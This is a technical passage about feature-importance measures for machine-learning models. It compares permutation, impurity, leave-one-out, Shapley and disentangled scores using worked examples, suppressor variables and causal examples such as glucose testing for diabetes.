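Impurity importance did much better than either permutation score, even though it is biased toward columns with many values and permutation importance is not. This is probably because the benchmark requires a good ranking of up to 100 columns. When many columns carry overlapping information, shuffling one barely changes a forest's predictions, and the small differences in loss are mostly noise, so the permutation ranking becomes arbitrary below the first few columns. Impurity importance uses every split in the forest, so it separates the weaker columns better.

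Conditional permutation importance makes the problem worse, since it scores each column only on information the others lack. The researchers' version also works poorly on small tables. To score a column, it divides every other column whose correlation with it is at least 0.5 into five bins, then shuffles the column within groups of rows that fall in the same bins. Three such correlated columns would give 125 groups. Since the method uses only a fifth of the training rows for scoring, many groups in a small table would have a single row, which shuffling can't change.

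Another comparison gave a similar result. The researchers tested *cforest*, which grows similar trees, and ranked its columns by permutation importance with a single shuffle. Their forest, which uses gains, did better on 19 of the 22 classification data sets, and its balanced accuracy (the average share of each class that a model classifies correctly) was 7.2 percentage points higher on average. The two programs differ in other ways, so the choice of score may not account for the whole gap.

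A method's place in the table depends on which other methods were included. Correlation came 12th out of 17 for classification in the benchmark by Milletich and his co-authors, while the closely related F-test was in the top four in *SelectArena*. Milletich's benchmark included many more tree-based methods, which filled most of the places above correlation. For some methods, including LightGBM and their own forest, Milletich and his co-authors tried several settings and reported the one with the best average score on the same data sets. Their forest came fifth when they chose the settings without using the data set being tested, based on the 14 classification data sets with complete results. The regression results are less certain because there were only eight data sets.

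Whether dropping columns helped depended on the downstream model. In 15 classification tables with more than 100 columns, the researchers compared the top 100 columns from their forest with the full table. On average, using every column raised the balanced accuracy of logistic regression by 2.2 points but lowered that of support vector machines by 5.8 and that of nearest neighbours by 7.5. Nearest neighbours cannot ignore an irrelevant column, because every column counts in the distance between two rows.

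The researchers also used artificial tables to check whether their forest's top columns were the informative ones. On the artificial classification tables, its first-ranked column was informative only 64% of the time. The forest placed 12th out of 17 on this measure, although it had placed fourth for prediction. In the tables with redundant columns, 83% of the columns it kept were informative or near copies of informative ones. Near copies help a downstream model almost as much as the originals, so a forest can rank well for prediction without identifying which columns determine the target.

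## What a high score allows one to infer

A benchmark on real data can't check a ranking against the rule that generated the data, because nobody knows that rule. The five-column example has a known rule, Y = X1 + X3·X4 + noise, where X2 is a near copy of X1 and X5 is random numbers. The table lists the example's scores from the earlier sections, assuming unlimited data.

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | What the row measures |
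|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Y | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | marginal association, straight lines only |
| Information gain (mutual information, in bits) | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | marginal association |
| LASSO coefficient, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | conditional association, straight lines only |
| Elastic net coefficient, λ = 0.1, λ₂ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a mixture of both, straight lines only |
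| Impurity importance, totally randomised trees | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | an average of marginal and conditional association |
| Permutation importance, true rule | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | reliance of this model |
| Permutation importance, split model | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2 | 2 | 0 | reliance of this model |
| Conditional permutation, true rule | 0.38 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | conditional association |
| Leave-one-out importance | 0.19 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | conditional association |

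The rows have different units, so scores are comparable only within a row. Every measure gives X1 a positive score and X5 a score of zero. X2 has a positive score in five of the nine rows, either because it is associated with Y on its own, because the elastic net spreads coefficients over correlated columns, or because the split model happens to use it. X3 and X4 also score above zero in five rows, but mostly different ones. The order of the columns in the rule also changes between rows. Correlation ranks X1 above X3, while leave-one-out importance ranks X3 above X1, although X1 and the product X3·X4 each contribute a variance of 1 to Y.

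Attention has no row because the rule doesn't determine the weights.

### What follows from a nonzero score

An analyst with real data has only the scores and wants to infer the associations from them. Ewald and colleagues worked out when this inference is valid. The table gives their results for four scores, including the marginal importance from the first section, which is how much a model with a single column improves on the best constant guess.

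| Nonzero score | Assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | among rows with the same target, the column is independent of the other columns | marginal association |
| Improvement from this column alone | both predictors are the best possible | marginal association |
| Conditional permutation importance | none, if the new values have the right distribution | conditional association |
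| Leave-one-out importance | both models are the best possible | conditional association |

The assumption for permutation importance is stricter than it looks, because under it a change in loss implies that the column has a marginal association with the target. Without that association, the column would be independent of the target and the other columns taken together, so shuffling it would not change the distribution of the rows or the loss.

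The assumption can fail even when the columns are independent of each other overall. It fails for X3 and X4, which are independent but usually have the same sign among rows with a high Y. Their permutation importance is 2 and their marginal association is zero. Correlated columns can mislead even more. In the simulation described in the first section, a linear model relied on two correlated columns that had neither kind of association with the target.

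Leave-one-out importance needs good models because a weak learner can benefit from a redundant column, as the gamma-ray classifiers did from density.

A zero score supports fewer conclusions than a high one. It can rule out an association only if the loss evaluates the whole predicted distribution, as cross-entropy does, and the model is the best possible, which nobody can verify in practice. Squared error, for example, misses a column that affects only the spread of the target. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, permutation importance missed a column that was associated with the target, probably because the model relied on a near copy of that column.

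These results are for exact scores, and an estimated score is almost never exactly zero. An estimate can be judged by comparing it with the scores of models retrained on shuffled targets. Confidence intervals are harder to construct because the usual formulas fail when the true score is at or near zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, widen the interval on both sides by s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the target and n is the number of rows. For 200 rows of the five-column example, this adds 0.14 on each side. The leave-one-out importance of X1 is only 0.19, so its interval would typically include zero even though X1 is in the rule.

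### Suppressors: useful columns unrelated to the target

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels of a brain recording. One picks up the brain signal z that a researcher wants to decode, mixed with a disturbance d such as the heartbeat. The other picks up only the disturbance:

- mixed channel = z + d
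- heartbeat channel = d

The signal and the heartbeat are independent, so the heartbeat channel has a correlation of zero with the target z. But the best linear model is

prediction = mixed channel − heartbeat channel = z

and it makes no errors. The heartbeat channel has a coefficient of −1, as large in size as the coefficient of the channel that contains the signal. If one shuffles it, the prediction becomes z + d − d′, where d′ is the heartbeat from another row. The error is d − d′, and its mean square is 2·Var(d). A stronger heartbeat therefore gives the channel a higher permutation importance, although the channel contains nothing about z.

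The heartbeat channel is a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from the mixed channel. It has no marginal association with the target but a strong conditional one. If the mixed channel reads 3, a heartbeat of 3 means that the signal is 0, and a heartbeat of 1 means that it is 2. If the signal z and the heartbeat d are normal with variance 1, the best prediction from the mixed channel alone has a squared error of 0.5, so the leave-one-out importance of the heartbeat channel is 0.5.

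A suppressor can have a larger weight than an informative feature. In another example from the same paper, two classes have different averages on one channel and the same average on the other, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. In the best linear classifier, the uninformative channel has twice the weight of the informative one. The correlation between the classifier's output and the class is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

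The heartbeat channel's score correctly shows that the model uses the channel and would predict worse without it. This is useful to an engineer who is building a device to decode brain signals and wants to know which electrodes to keep. But the score is misleading as a guide to where a brain function is located, because the channel alone carries no information about the target. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

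Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, take the second view and define a column as important only if it has a marginal association with the target. For a two-class problem with correlated noise, they derived formulas for a range of scores and found that most give a suppressor some importance. A suppressor's permutation importance is zero only if the noise in the two columns is uncorrelated. The pattern, a score defined as the covariance between a column and the model's output, does give suppressors zero. In the brain recording the output is z, so the pattern is Var(z) for the mixed channel and 0 for the heartbeat channel.

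Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that the misreading has practical consequences. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to determine whether a reading is high for that patient. A doctor who sees a high importance for age might conclude that the disease is more common in older people, or reject a sound model because they think age should not matter. A hiring model with a nonzero weight on sex may be exploiting a difference between men and women or removing that difference from another measurement, and the weight alone does not show which.

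However, requiring a marginal association also excludes real interactions. In the five-column example, the pattern scores for the true rule are 1, 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, so they credit the near copy and miss both X3 and X4. Martin and Haufe (2026) acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that one-column scores are insufficient for this reason.

Suppressors and pure interactions both have zero marginal and positive conditional association with the target, but correlations between the columns often help to tell them apart. The heartbeat channel, a suppressor, correlates with the mixed channel because it can remove noise only from a column that shares that noise. X3 and X4, which form a pure interaction, are independent of each other and of every other column.

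### Dividing credit between correlated columns

Leave-one-out importance is close to zero when a column has a very close copy, even if its coefficient is large. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. They accept that zero is technically correct, since the model predicts just as well without the column, but think many users would conclude that the target doesn't depend on it.

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the score by the part of the column's variance that the other columns cannot predict, which turns 0.19 into 1 for X1. The five columns then score 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, so only the columns in the rule have nonzero scores. But if two columns are nearly identical, both numbers in the fraction are close to zero and the ratio is very hard to estimate. Random forests also make the estimate too low when the columns are correlated. As a remedy, they fit a linear regression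 first and then a forest to its residuals.

Removing correlated columns together, as Hooker and Mentch recommend, gives X1 and X2 a joint importance of 1 but doesn't show how to divide it between them.

Shapley values divide the reduction in squared error among the columns. Each column's share is the improvement it brings when it enters the model, averaged over all orders in which the columns can enter.

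Suppose Y = 5·U + noise, where U has variance 1, and a second column V has a correlation of 0.8 with U but does not appear in the formula for Y. U alone reduces the mean squared error by 25, V alone by 25·0.8² = 16, and both together by 25.

| Order | Credit to U | Credit to V |
|---|---|---|
| U first, then V | 25 | 0 |
| V first, then U | 9 | 16 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17 | 8 |

The credits always add up to the total improvement, here 25, but V gets almost a third of it even though Y is computed without V. Ewald and colleagues prove that, for the best possible model, a nonzero score of this kind implies that the column is associated with the target given at least one set of other columns. That set can be empty, as it is for V. The score therefore does not show whether V is still associated with Y once U is known.

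Verdinelli and Wasserman see little reason to prefer Shapley values to leave-one-out scores. If a table has d identical copies of a column, each gets only 1/d of the credit, so with many copies they all look unimportant. Shapley values also average over many models with few columns, which predict badly and which nobody would use. A leave-one-out score of 7.2 means that squared error rises by 7.2 when the column is removed, but a Shapley value of 7.2 has no plain meaning. Calculating Shapley values exactly also requires a model for every subset of the columns, which is 1,024 models for ten columns.

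Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, propose a way to divide the credit without all these models. For U and V, if they are normally distributed, it works as follows:

1. Write the columns as mixtures of two independent columns with variance 1: U = 0.894·Z1 + 0.447·Z2 and V = 0.447·Z1 + 0.894·Z2.
2. Score the independent columns. The rule becomes Y = 4.47·Z1 + 2.24·Z2 + noise, so Z1 has an importance of 20 and Z2 of 5.
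3. Pass the importance back, using the squares of the weights in step 1. U gets 0.8·20 + 0.2·5 = 17, and V gets 0.2·20 + 0.8·5 = 8.

The result equals the Shapley values, as it always does for a linear rule with two normal columns of equal variance. With more columns or a curved rule, the two methods can differ. For other distributions, the method finds the independent columns by optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another with the least movement.

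Du and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation with eight additional irrelevant columns and 2,000 rows, using random forests and averaging over 100 repetitions. The leave-one-out importance of U was much lower at a correlation of 0.8 than at 0.2. The version divided by the unpredictable variance also fell, perhaps because of the forest bias that Verdinelli and Wasserman found. Shapley values and disentangled importance both gave U a score of at least 16 and V a positive score. Disentangled importance took much less computing time than Shapley values.

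Du and colleagues count the credit to V as a success because they want to describe which measurements carry the predictive signal, but it is an error for someone who wants to know which columns are in the rule. They warn that a high score doesn't mean a column is indispensable, and that the method is unsuitable for choosing a small set of columns. They applied the method to 611 HIV samples, with 832 features in 14 groups, to predict whether the virus resisted an antibody. Groups describing where the antibody binds and the sugars on the virus's surface scored highest. Several of these groups are correlated, so the scores show where the signal appears but not which group an analyst could leave out.

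The division also depends on the choice of independent columns. Suppose two columns are identical. Du and colleagues give a version in which the first independent column equals the shared values and each copy gets the full importance, so the scores add up to twice the explained variance. The three-step method instead approaches an equal split as the correlation goes to 1. Both results follow from the same definition, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

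### Why no score gives the effect of changing a feature

Martin and Haufe use an example in which a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The measured value is

glucose = 85 + 0.4·(carbohydrates eaten) + 40·(1 if the patient has diabetes, otherwise 0) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. The arrows in the causal diagram run from causes to effects:

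**carbohydrates → glucose ← diabetes**

Carbohydrates and diabetes are independent in this example. But suppose the glucose reading is 129.

| Carbohydrates eaten | Expected glucose without diabetes | Expected glucose with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 129 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 129 | 99.8% |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 15% |
| 110 | 129 | 169 | under 0.01% |

A large breakfast explains the high blood sugar reading, so diabetes becomes unlikely. A good model therefore gives carbohydrates a strong negative weight, and their conditional permutation and leave-one-out importance are both positive. Carbohydrates are a suppressor, like the heartbeat channel. The weight and the importance scores do not show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

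Glucose scores high as a predictor of diabetes by every measure, including correlation, but lowering it wouldn't remove the disease. A patient who skips breakfast lowers the reading and still has diabetes, because the disease raises glucose.

Martin and Haufe modify Shapley values to remove the false credit to carbohydrates. When they score one column, they calculate what would happen if someone set the other columns by hand instead of observing them. Setting the glucose level by hand removes both arrows that point to it, so carbohydrates carry no information about diabetes and score zero. The analyst has to know the causal diagram from other sources, and the calculation assumes that the diagram omits no common causes. Even this causal version doesn't measure the effect of changing the scored column, because it treats that column as observed. Glucose therefore keeps its positive score.

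A score computed from a table cannot show whether changing a feature would change the outcome. Suppose X and Y are normal columns, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. X may cause Y, with Y = 0.5·X + noise, or Y may cause X, with X = 0.5·Y + noise. Both rules produce tables with the same distribution, so every score in this report and every model trained on the tables would be the same apart from chance. But raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.5 under the first rule and leaves Y unchanged under the second.

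The distinction matters when people act on scores. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and salary has a high importance. A higher salary on the form will change the model's prediction, but finding out whether a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay requires an experiment or causal knowledge of how salary and repayment are connected.
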